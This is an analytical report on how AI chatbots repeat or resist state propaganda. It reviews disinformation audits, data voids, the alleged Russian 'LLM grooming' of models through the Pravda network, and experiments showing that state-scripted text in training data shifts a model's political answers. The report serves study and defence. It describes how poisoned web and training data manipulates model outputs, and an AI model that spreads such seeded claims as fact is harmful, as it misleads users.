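| Makhortykh and colleagues, October 2023 | 28 questions about the war in Ukraine; three chatbots | Answers that differ at least partly from experts' | 27% to 44%, depending on the chatbot |
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims with innocent, leading and malign prompts; ten chatbots | False claims repeated | 33% |
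| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions about Russian claims; four chatbots | False claims confirmed | 5% |
| Same test | Same questions and chatbots | Pravda sites cited | 8% |
| ISD, October 2025 | 300 neutral and slanted queries in five languages; four chatbots | Russian state-attributed sources cited | 18% overall; just over 10% for neutral queries |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Five Pravda narratives | False claims repeated | Half |
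| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims from the news in general; 11 chatbots | False claims repeated | Over 28% |
| NewsGuard, April 2026 | Ten Russian claims with innocent and leading prompts; Claude | False claims repeated | 15% |
| Estonian benchmark, June 2026 | 14 subjects of Russian influence operations in three languages | Graded answers, higher is better | 88.9 for GPT-5.4 |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | Claims rejected | About 75% |
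| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | False claims that favour China; 17 chatbots | Failure to debunk | 53% for Chinese chatbots, 24% for Western ones |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news; five models | Alignment with Kremlin narratives | Under 10%, and lower for ordinary questions |

Greene and Shapiro's audit is the best guide to how chatbots answer ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine, and it suggests that they usually don't repeat the Kremlin's position. The higher rates apply more to people who ask about a false story they have already seen, or who want help spreading one.

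### What the audits leave out

Most of these audits concern Russia. NewsGuard has also tested Chinese and Iranian claims, FDD's study discusses state media from Qatar and Turkey, and Greene and Shapiro are working with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, on narratives linked to the Chinese Communist Party. None of the audits was designed to test false claims by Ukraine, Israel or the United States.

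Audits could also ask chatbots about Ukrainian claims that were probably wrong, in the same three ways that NewsGuard asks about Russian claims. In November 2022, for example, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. President Zelensky said it was Russian, but Polish and NATO leaders concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. Without such questions, we can't tell whether a chatbot weighs evidence well or simply rejects Russian claims, since either approach would score well on most existing tests. Only a chatbot that weighs evidence well would help a user who asked who fired the missile.

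The audits of false claims also don't measure how often chatbots reject true ones. A chatbot that dismissed every statement by the Russian Defence Ministry would get a perfect score on a test of the ministry's false claims, but it would also dismiss the ministry's admission that 89 Russian soldiers died at Makiivka. If it treated the invented ministry the same way, it would wrongly reject the 28% of announcements that were true. An audit that mixed true and false claims from the same government would show this error, and developers would have less reason to train chatbots to reject everything from an unpopular source.

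Auditors usually choose settled claims so that they can score the answers. Makhortykh and colleagues, however, asked for the number of Russian soldiers killed in the full-scale invasion, which is still uncertain. They accepted any figure between 120,000 and 240,000, a range based on Western media reports and claims by the Ukrainian authorities. The chatbots' figures ran from 34,000 to 300,000. Some of these were surely wrong, but the accepted range came partly from one side in the war. A chatbot that used a count of obituaries to give a number below the range, and explained that it was a minimum, would have been marked wrong despite having good evidence.

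A factual test can also miss loaded wording such as "liberated". *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) measures which side of the Russia-Ukraine war a model's answers are closer to, using categories such as emotional manipulation and choice of place names. In the study, models had stable leanings across different prompts, and standard measures of factual accuracy didn't detect them.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask about these claims. Researchers write test questions themselves or generate them with software, and usually send each one on its own, although real users may argue with a chatbot at length. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregated data on what people ask. Researchers could then weight each type of question by how often people ask it and estimate how many users receive a false answer, which they can't do from failure rates alone.

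## When only state-linked sites have covered a claim

Sadeghi reports in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that when NewsGuard asked the leading chatbots about the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha, every one except China's DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity and rejected the Kremlin's denials. News organisations had covered Bucha at length in many languages, so the chatbots had plenty of evidence against the denials. They had no such coverage to draw on for the supposed capture of Volnoye, which no mainstream outlet wrote about.

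A chatbot can prefer Reuters to TASS only if Reuters has covered the claim. If every search result repeats the Russian Defence Ministry, changing their ranking doesn't help. The arithmetic for the invented town still applies in a data void, and gives a 28% chance that the town has fallen once the attackers have announced its capture. But the search results all report that it has fallen, so the chatbot has to work out for itself that they are weak evidence.

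### How data voids arise

Newspapers don't report that control of a village hasn't changed, so there may be no true report to contradict a false report that it was captured.

Propagandists can also create a void by inventing a detail. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed that the attack had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military told NewsGuard that it had no F-16 instructor of that name, but You.com's and Meta's chatbots repeated the story as fact. Sadeghi writes that the name, though common in Denmark, had once been associated only with an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant. A search for the pilot would mostly find the false story, because nobody else had any reason to write about him.

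In other cases, good reporting exists but the chatbot can't reach it. Many newspapers block AI companies' software. Chatbots also use different search tools. FDD reports that Claude uses Brave and Gemini uses Google's own index, so one could find good reporting that the other misses. The language of the question matters too. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were particularly prone to cite the Pravda network when asked in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, which have fewer reliable sources to draw on.

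Any government that controls access to an event can benefit from a lack of independent reporting. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), in announcing its study, lists the Gulf of Tonkin incident among invented stories that governments have used to justify wars. In August 1964, the United States said that North Vietnamese boats had attacked its destroyers for a second time. The second attack almost certainly never happened, but no independent reporter was there to check, and Congress authorised military action within days.

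### Four kinds of answer

GDI built its questions from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims on these topics. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer went on to question it, which is why the two models look equally bad in these figures. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers in which it repeated one, and Mistral in 48%. Claude questioned or contradicted the claim in 60% of such answers, and Mistral in 20%. The table converts these percentages into shares of all 128 answers, assuming that the remaining answers attributed the claim without comment. The examples are from Mistral's eight attempts at the question about Volnoye.

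| Kind of answer | Mistral's example | Claude | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not repeat the claim | Finds no evidence of the capture | 30% | 29% |
| Repeats and questions it | Cites the ministry, but warns that it sometimes exaggerates | 42% | 14% |
| Attributes it without comment | Gives only the ministry's statement | 8% | 23% |
| Presents it as true | States that Russia has taken the village | 20% | 34% |

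If the first two kinds are acceptable, Claude gave an acceptable answer 72% of the time and Mistral 43%.

The comparison is less precise than it would be with 128 independent answers. If GDI asked every question eight times, as it did with Volnoye, there were only 16 questions. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 128 answers would give about as much precision as 28 independent ones. The difference in how often the models presented claims as true could then be due to chance, though the difference in how often they questioned claims probably isn't.

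GDI also chose these topics because they are difficult. Alyukov and colleagues expect users to see false claims of this sort only rarely, because they require a very specific question, a poorly covered topic and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards. Greene and Shapiro found much lower rates for questions about Ukraine, which is consistent with that. GDI's results also may not apply to every product built on these models. When Demos criticised Mistral's models, Mistral told Euronews that its ready-made agent, Vibe Work, has reasoning and context checks built in, unlike the raw models Demos studied.

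### The answers about Volnoye

Two of Mistral's answers treated a lack of reports in opposite ways. One took ISW's silence about Volnoye as a lack of evidence that Russia had captured the village. The other stated the capture as fact and added that no recent information showed Ukraine had retaken the village, but nobody would have reported a recapture if Russia had never taken it. That answer also described the situation "as of August 2026", although the ministry's announcement was from 19 July and couldn't show who held the village in August.

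Claude's answer handled the source better than the wording. It began by copying the summary of Sputnik's *Russian Forces Liberate Volnoye in Dnepropetrovsk Region* (2026) almost word for word, including "liberated" and the phrase "on Sunday", which means little to someone reading weeks later.

Other Russian coverage supports Claude's caveat that all the reports it found relied on the ministry. RT published the announcement at 13:31 Moscow time, half an hour before Sputnik, and the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta used the same headline as RT. All three cited the ministry. Sputnik credited the capture to Russia's "Yug" (South) group of forces, while Rossiyskaya Gazeta credited "Vostok" (East). This difference is more likely to be one outlet's error than a sign of separate reporting, but a system that looks for independent reports might misread it.

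GDI says there was no mainstream coverage because the capture never happened, but a lack of newspaper coverage about a small village can't prove this. Anyone who tests chatbots on data voids has the same shortage of evidence as the chatbots. That shortage matters less when judging the answers that stated the capture as fact, because Mistral had no good evidence for the claim, and stating it as fact would have been unjustified even if it had turned out to be true.

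All of GDI's topics came from Kremlin-aligned sites, so the study doesn't show whether the models are as likely to accept other governments' claims. A fair comparison would also test them on villages whose recapture only the Ukrainian military had announced.

### Blocking 191 sites

GDI also tested whether an exclusion list would help. It blocked Claude from using 191 sites and compared 34 answers given with the list to 34 matching answers given without it. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list, but for only one with it. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers without the list and 13 with it.

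The trial was too small to show that exclusion doesn't work. A standard calculation that treats the answers as independent shows that the results are consistent with anything from a 14-percentage-point fall in agreement, which would roughly halve it, to a 31-point rise.

If the list really had no effect, the most likely reason is that the same claims were available elsewhere. According to Sadeghi, NewsGuard found in May 2025 that some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but still repeated Russian falsehoods, now from other unreliable Russian sources. Claude may also have taken the claim from the question, since anyone who asks whether Russia has taken a village supplies the idea. The idea is plausible because Russian troops do take villages.

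Claude may have learned older claims in training, and DFRLab points out that blocking a site from search results doesn't remove it from a model's training data. Training can't explain an answer about Volnoye, because the announcement came only weeks before GDI's test. GDI could narrow down the reasons for the 13 answers that agreed with the claim by checking which pages Claude read before each one.

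An exclusion list could make some answers worse. If Claude can't access TASS or Sputnik but finds a copy on a small site that has dropped the ministry's name, it has less information to show that the claim came from a government at war. GDI's comparison of the two models is weak evidence for this, because the models differ in many other ways. Claude read more state-aligned and sanctioned sites than Mistral, which GDI never saw reading TASS, RT or Sputnik, yet Mistral presented claims as true more often. The comparison does show that a model can avoid the best-known state outlets and still repeat their claims as fact.

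### Grooming or thin coverage

NewsGuard blames these failures largely on deliberate grooming by Russia, while Alyukov and colleagues blame thin coverage.

Some Russian propagandists want to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, the former Florida police officer associated with Storm-1516's fake newspapers, told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". He has also claimed to have infected about 35% of the world's AI, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). These boasts are better evidence of intent than of success. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

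To compare the two explanations, Alyukov and colleagues looked at which questions led chatbots to cite the Pravda network. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce citations on all kinds of questions. But 20 of the 34 citations came from questions they had modelled on obscure Pravda stories, and the other 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions. This is good evidence that data voids matter, but weaker evidence against grooming, because a network built to influence chatbots would also succeed first on topics with the least competition from other sources.

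The researchers reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. But its operators can't know what people will ask. Since machine translation is cheap, they may find it easier to copy everything than to look for gaps.

NewsGuard accepts that data voids matter. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, wrote in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sources are often the only news AI models can access. The disagreement is about whether the number of copies also matters. If thin coverage explains the problem, one Sputnik article may be enough to mislead a chatbot, and thousands of copies add little. If flooding works, chatbots should repeat a heavily copied claim more often than an equally obscure claim with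 one source.

NewsGuard says the Pravda network published an average of about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports both the network's supposed output of 3.6 million articles a year and the 207 false claims that NewsGuard had identified. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 17,400, which is close to NewsGuard's average. If NewsGuard calculated the average this way, it treated every article on the network as being about one of those claims, which can't be right.

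Researchers could test this better by taking many false claims with equally little independent coverage, counting the copies of each, and checking whether chatbots repeat the most copied ones more often. They could also remove only the network's pages from the search results and leave the TASS originals. If the answers stayed the same, the copies probably didn't mislead the chatbot. GDI's trial can't show this because it removed 191 sites at once.

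### Russian-language answers in Latvia

Neither explanation fits the results of a large study in Latvia very well. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's October 2026 election. The researchers asked four AI assistants 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks, and counted citations of sources that hostile states own or influence. Such sources appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

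The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and the assistants did not cite hostile sources more often as the election approached. Both results count against grooming as the explanation. But the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which counts against thin coverage as the explanation too. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that Claude, for example, used material from Russia's Central Election Commission to explain how Latvians vote, although Latvian authorities publish the same information.

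How often an assistant cites hostile sources probably depends a lot on its search system. Gemini cited them in 57.5% of its Russian answers and OpenAI's search service did so in 16.8%, though both could draw on the same web. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped using Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, possibly because Anthropic or its search provider had changed a filter.

A topic that is well documented in Latvian may have little independent coverage in Russian, so data voids could explain part of the difference between languages. But not all minority languages have this problem. In a similar study of Sweden's 2026 election, hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of Russian answers but in less than 1% of Arabic and Somali answers.

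The Latvian study measured citations, not false claims, and the assistants' answers to factual questions were mostly accurate. Its main rate depends on the researchers' judgement about which outlets Russia influences. The most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. When they counted only sources owned by hostile states, the rate for answers in Russian fell to 17.8%, still far above the 1.4% for answers in Latvian.

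### What a chatbot can do in a data void

Claude's caveat that it had found no independent confirmation of the capture is useful whether or not Russia planned the gap in coverage. A better answer would also have given the date of the announcement and avoided the word "liberated". Claude could have searched for Vilne, the Ukrainian form of the name, before concluding that nobody had confirmed the capture.

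Chatbots seldom tell users that a source is state media. In the Latvian study, only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. Search engines could help by warning chatbots when a query returns poor results. Alyukov and colleagues say that search engines already show such warnings to people, but inconsistently.

Chatbots could instead decline to answer. Like exclusion, this doesn't help users who have already seen the claim, and many true reports also begin with a single source. Declining makes more sense when a request assumes the claim is true. If someone asks for a biography of Jepp Hansen, the fighter pilot, almost anything the chatbot writes will add to the fabrication.

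Excluding pages may work better when something replaces them. NewsGuard sells a system that removes false articles and gives the model a debunk, and the company says models then reject the false claims. This is plausible, since the debunk was the only information the model had on the subject. But somebody has to investigate the claim first, and once they publish the result, state-linked sites are no longer the only ones that have covered it.

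Alyukov and colleagues therefore want more support for journalism and research, and want search companies to work with news organisations to fill voids in advance. Nobody can send a reporter to every village on the front, but a group that maps the whole front each day can check many claims. On 3 July 2026, President Putin and Russian commanders claimed that Russian forces had seized Kostyantynivka, a city in eastern Ukraine. ISW (2026) called the claim false in its 4 July assessment, which a chatbot could find by searching for the city.

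For Volnoye, Mistral could report only that ISW had not mentioned the village. Groups like ISW could make such omissions more informative by publishing a daily list of places they checked and found unchanged, regardless of which army claimed to have taken them.

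## State media in training data, and filtering it out

Blocking TASS from Claude's searches has no effect on what Claude learned from TASS in pretraining. A model can't learn from old articles who held Volnoye in July 2026, but those articles may influence how it describes the Russian government and which verb it uses when an army takes a village. Developers who want to exclude state media therefore have to decide before training whether to filter the training data too, because nobody has an easy way to remove one source's influence afterwards without damaging the model.

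### Official text in a Chinese web archive

The most detailed evidence comes from China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print as news. Both party and commercial newspapers print them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) combines 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. It calls the two collections state-coordinated media.

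They then searched for the same text in CulturaX, a public training dataset that includes 189 million Chinese web pages from Common Crawl. Their software compared the five-word sequences in each page with those in the articles and gave each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Menus and advertisements on a web page can lower its score even when the page contains a copied article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs were copied from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% were.

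About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64%. The rate was higher for pages about politics, between 3% and 24% depending on which leader or institution they named. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

Most of the matched pages share some passages with a propaganda article rather than reprinting it, and many combine unrelated items on a single web page. Waight and colleagues think the matches arise mainly because official wording spreads across the Chinese internet, often without any order to print it. They found 41 times as many matched pages as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison leaves out copies of Wikipedia elsewhere. When they searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the scripts, the ratio fell to about 12.

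OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of the same text in the companies' models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it continued with something close to the original. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

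Some of the state phrases are slogans about Xi Jinping's thought, which a model could have learned from thousands of pages. The researchers therefore also tested the models on random three-sentence passages from widely printed scripts. The models reproduced some of these too, which is better evidence that their training data included whole articles.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether official text in training data changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2 13B, Meta's open-weight model. They chose it partly because its original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 Chinese documents from one of three collections, then used the same English examples to train every copy to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a Llama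 2 that had no extra training on Chinese text.

| Extra training text | What it tests | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | The starting point | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Chinese web pages that don't match state-coordinated media | More Chinese text of any kind | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| State-controlled news without a script, on similar topics and dates | News under state control | No, it is a hybrid |
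| Scripted news | The government's own wording | No, it is a democracy |

After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o judged its answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. If the training had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%. The other two collections also raised it, but by less. The unscripted news covered similar events, so the government's wording probably explains most of the difference between the effects of scripted and unscripted news. The training also affected answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

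The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, and a small change counts as much as a large one. The model was also trained on the scripted articles last, and later training data tends to have more influence. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be mixed in with everything else. The researchers got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but they present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of the effect on ChatGPT.

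### The same question in two languages

If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, commercial models should describe Beijing more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one originally in Chinese and one in English, after translation into the same language. They judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% for other questions.

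With an AI model as the judge, the figure for China was 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The gap between languages was wider in each company's larger model. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The result for China also held for real questions, including 822 that people had asked ChatGPT about Xi or the Communist Party.

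These comparisons don't test accuracy, so they are better evidence of how a model frames events than of whether it will get the facts of a battle wrong. A more favourable answer may be just as accurate as the English one, which isn't a neutral standard because English-language text has its own slants.

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. These include Ukraine, Israel, Hungary and Vietnam, but not Russia or China. The researchers asked the models roughly 134 questions per country, in both the national language and English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the freest countries, there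 was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable.

The pattern was similar when the researchers used Spanish instead of English for comparison or used other measures of press freedom. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models weren't simply more positive about every government in those languages.

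The original tests used models from 2024 and earlier, and Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of them on newer ones. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, describes a new run with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A panel of six AI models judged the answers, an improvement on the original tests, in which GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's. The researchers report in Good Authority, a political science publication, that GPT-5.5 still favours those in power more in the languages of countries with less open media.

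*Memorization Evidence* also repeated the phrase test on ten newer models, with changed instructions because some models, notably Gemini, commented on the Chinese text in English instead of continuing it. Small differences between the old and new completion rates may therefore come from the changed instructions.

### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their results could have a more benign explanation. People writing in Chinese may simply be more favourable to China than people writing in English, without any instruction from the state. The Llama experiment is the best evidence that this doesn't fully explain the results, since scripted news had more effect than unscripted news about similar events. But ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable to China, so public sentiment could account for part of the gap.

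The experiment can't fully separate sentiment from state control, because the ordinary pages come from a censored internet. If officials delete critical posts, the remaining text will be friendlier to the government even if no official wrote it.

The comparison of 37 countries shows a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from the others in many other ways. The researchers cite work suggesting that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative news, so some of the pattern could come from gloomier coverage in countries with a free press. Companies also train their models further after pretraining, and if they do this mostly in English, the English answers may have changed more than answers in other languages.

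The researchers argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies. There is good evidence that it has some effect, but nobody outside the companies can say how large the effect is in a commercial model.

### State outlets in 136 countries

Li and colleagues counted state media by web address instead of by wording. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, taken from two public training datasets built from Common Crawl. Common Crawl revisits some pages, and the dataset keeps the repeated copies because models may train on all of them. Without the repeats, it has 58 million articles.

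State media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. State-controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent public media fell from 0.22% of all English pages to about 0.01%. Controlled outlets grew only slightly over the same period, from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%.

Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump in state media's share, which began in 2024, to other publishers blocking web crawlers. FDD says major news sites block them because AI companies don't pay for access. An earlier jump, in 2016, came from state-controlled outlets, whose pages more than doubled. A company could reverse much of the recent change without filtering anything by licensing articles from independent broadcasters.

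The figures also depend on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year, so Voice of America counts as controlled even in 2013. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The 2025 ratings also make the United States the largest source of controlled English pages, with about 9.2 million to Russia's 8.3 million, so filtering English text by level of control would remove more American pages than Russian ones.

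State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. The last column below shows the share from controlled outlets. Some of the rest comes from unrated outlets.

| Language | State media's share of pages | Part from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
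| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Hungarian | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in languages that are scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Turkmen fits that description well. Uyghur is scarcer still, with only 166,000 pages in the dataset, but its state-controlled outlets may belong to more than one government. Some of these pages may come from Radio Free Asia, which published in Uyghur for years and belongs to the same American agency as Voice of America.

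### What a list of sites would miss

Blocking government addresses and 3,383 Chinese news sites would have removed only 12.2% of the pages that Waight and colleagues matched to official text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, though they think they missed some sites. It would have removed 7.64% of all the Chinese pages.

Deleting all of those sites would therefore have removed 7.64% of the pages and 12.2% of the matches, about 1.6 times as many matches as deleting the same number of pages at random. If pages with known addresses match at the overall rate, about one deleted page in 38 would have contained a match. Many of the others would also be state-controlled news, but a developer trying to remove the government's scripts would have deleted a lot of other text and kept most of the scripted passages.

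A shorter list would catch even less. The ten sites with the most matches had about 21,000 between them, less than 1% of the total. One is the state news agency Xinhua, but others belong to a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and another is for reading fiction. Those three are unlikely to be on a list of state media.

A rough check comes from Li and colleagues, who found that state outlets supplied 0.2% of Chinese pages, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two teams used different datasets and looked for different material, so the ratio isn't exact, but it also suggests that most official Chinese wording reaches training data through sites other than the state outlets' own.

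A list of web addresses may work better against the Pravda network, because a developer could use it to delete the network's own pages from Common Crawl data. Copies of Russian state media on other sites would remain.

Developers could instead match training data against a collection of official articles, as Waight and colleagues did, and delete only the passages that overlap. The Chinese collection took years of research, and developers would need another for every other government whose claims they wanted to filter.

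Even with perfect matching, filtering would probably reduce the influence of state media without eliminating it, because it can't restore the criticism that censors have deleted. The ordinary web pages in the Llama experiment are close to what a developer would have after such filtering, since the researchers had left out pages that matched state-coordinated media. Training on them still made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, though it continued to call China an autocracy.

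### How TildeOpen filtered Russian text

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes a language model whose training data was filtered by source. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, trained the model on 34 European languages and published its weights. The developers first removed sites on public and private blacklists, including outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text.

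They then used a standard method to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups of texts that use similar words. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues say the law requires them to remove the banned sites. But the EU's rules are about broadcasting, and it is less clear than they suggest that training a model on an article counts as broadcasting it. They justify the second step by pointing to Russian censorship. Since March 2022, Russians who publicly oppose the war have risked up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 tightened the limits on what they can say about LGBT people. The developers argue that Russian text on these subjects mostly reflects one permitted view, and that a model trained on it would present that view as what Russian speakers think.

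This is a better argument than one based on who owns an outlet, because censorship also affects private blogs and forums. But the filter selects by subject rather than opinion, so it could easily delete an article about the war by exiled Russian journalists along with one by RIA Novosti, since both use many of the same words. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

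They also treat Russian as a special case, and say that text in the model's other languages comes from places where people can express a range of views. Li and colleagues' figures suggest this is too generous. State media make up a larger share of the Turkish, Hungarian and Serbian text than of the Russian, and nearly all of it comes from controlled outlets. Those countries may well tolerate more dissent than Russia, but a developer worried about government influence would have reason to check text in their languages too.

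Nobody has measured whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the model's grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation, but not its political bias. To isolate the filter's effect, they would have needed to train a second model without it, which they couldn't afford. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

Researchers could afford a smaller experiment. They could start with an existing model, as Waight and colleagues did, and further train one copy on unfiltered Russian text, one on text with banned sites removed, and one on text passed through both of Tilde's filters. They could then ask each copy about the war, in both Russian and English. Some questions should cover points on which the Russian government was right, to check that filtering doesn't just make the model reject all of the government's claims.

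### What a model would lose

A model trained without Russian state outlets would still learn much of what Russia claims, because other outlets report it. Those outlets usually name the speaker and often explain what is wrong with the claim. The model's training data about the war would therefore contain "Russia says it has liberated the town" more often than "Our troops have liberated the town". The best argument for filtering is that it removes the versions of these claims that lack attribution or criticism.

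But foreign reporters choose which statements to pass on. They covered Russia's admission of its losses at Makiivka, and would cover any major announcement by Moscow or Beijing. They pay far less attention to the government of Turkmenistan, whose routine statements, legal arguments and occasional admissions may appear only in its own media. Filtering out state media would therefore leave the largest gaps for governments that already get the least coverage in the training data.

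Filtering could also make a model worse at recognising official language. A model trained on a lot of Russian state media may have learned that "liberated" is the ministry's word. If a search returns an unsigned page about Volnoye that uses this word, the model might infer where the text came from. A model without that training may have only the site's name to go on, which is misleading if the page was copied from somewhere else. The problem would be worst if developers filtered the training data but not search, because the model would still retrieve TASS reports but would have learned less about TASS.

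Filtering out state media would also weaken the model's basic ability to use small languages. Removing every state outlet would delete almost a fifth of the Uyghur pages and 7% of the pages in Māori, whose state outlets are all independent broadcasters. Removing only state-controlled outlets would delete no Māori pages, but would still remove about a tenth of the Uyghur text.

Short of deleting all state media, developers could label each page with its publisher during training, or limit repetition. Models are more likely to memorise text that they see many times, so a developer could keep one copy of a scripted passage and delete the others, even one in the middle of a biotech company's web page. The model would still learn what the government said, but from one page instead of thousands. The same rule would delete the extra copies of a Reuters story that 200 newspapers had printed, so the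 developer could apply it without deciding which governments to distrust.

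## How models weigh named sources in retrieved text

Filtering the training data doesn't change what a search returns. When Claude looked up Volnoye, it received pages from Russian state media with the outlets' names attached, and had to decide how much weight to give those names. Researchers study such decisions by giving a model conflicting texts and changing only the sources' names, their past records, or the number of copies of each text.

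### Invented sources and invented facts

A model asked about TASS and Reuters already has information about both, and perhaps about the event. To avoid the influence of prior knowledge, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts in *Whose Facts Win?*. In one example, a table credited to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives the date of birth of Sarah Kim, a fictional small business owner, as 15 October 1986. A second table, otherwise identical, gives it as 14 August 1987. The model must choose the correct date by answering A or B.

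The researchers made 7,440 such pairs about subjects such as people, buildings, events and products. They used four kinds of source: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. They tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

A model may favour one date, or whichever table comes first, regardless of the source. The researchers therefore measured how much its answer changed when they named the sources:

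source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when the researchers credit that date to the registry and the other to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this shift over all the pairs, with the tables in both orders. "Preference" here means only a shift in probability, and the researchers explicitly avoid attributing beliefs to the models.

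All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference for larger circulation disappeared when the researchers changed the word "circulation" to "Article ID" and kept the numbers, so the size of the numbers alone didn't explain it.

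Nothing in the tables showed which date was right, so the best answer was that nobody could tell. The researchers added that option, and eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10% when the tables had no sources. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

The invented newspapers had names like "The [town] Herald" but no record of accurate reporting. Storm-1516 gives its fake American newspapers similar names, so they could benefit from this preference before anyone investigates them. Bought followers could help a propaganda account in the same way.

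### When the government is a party to the war

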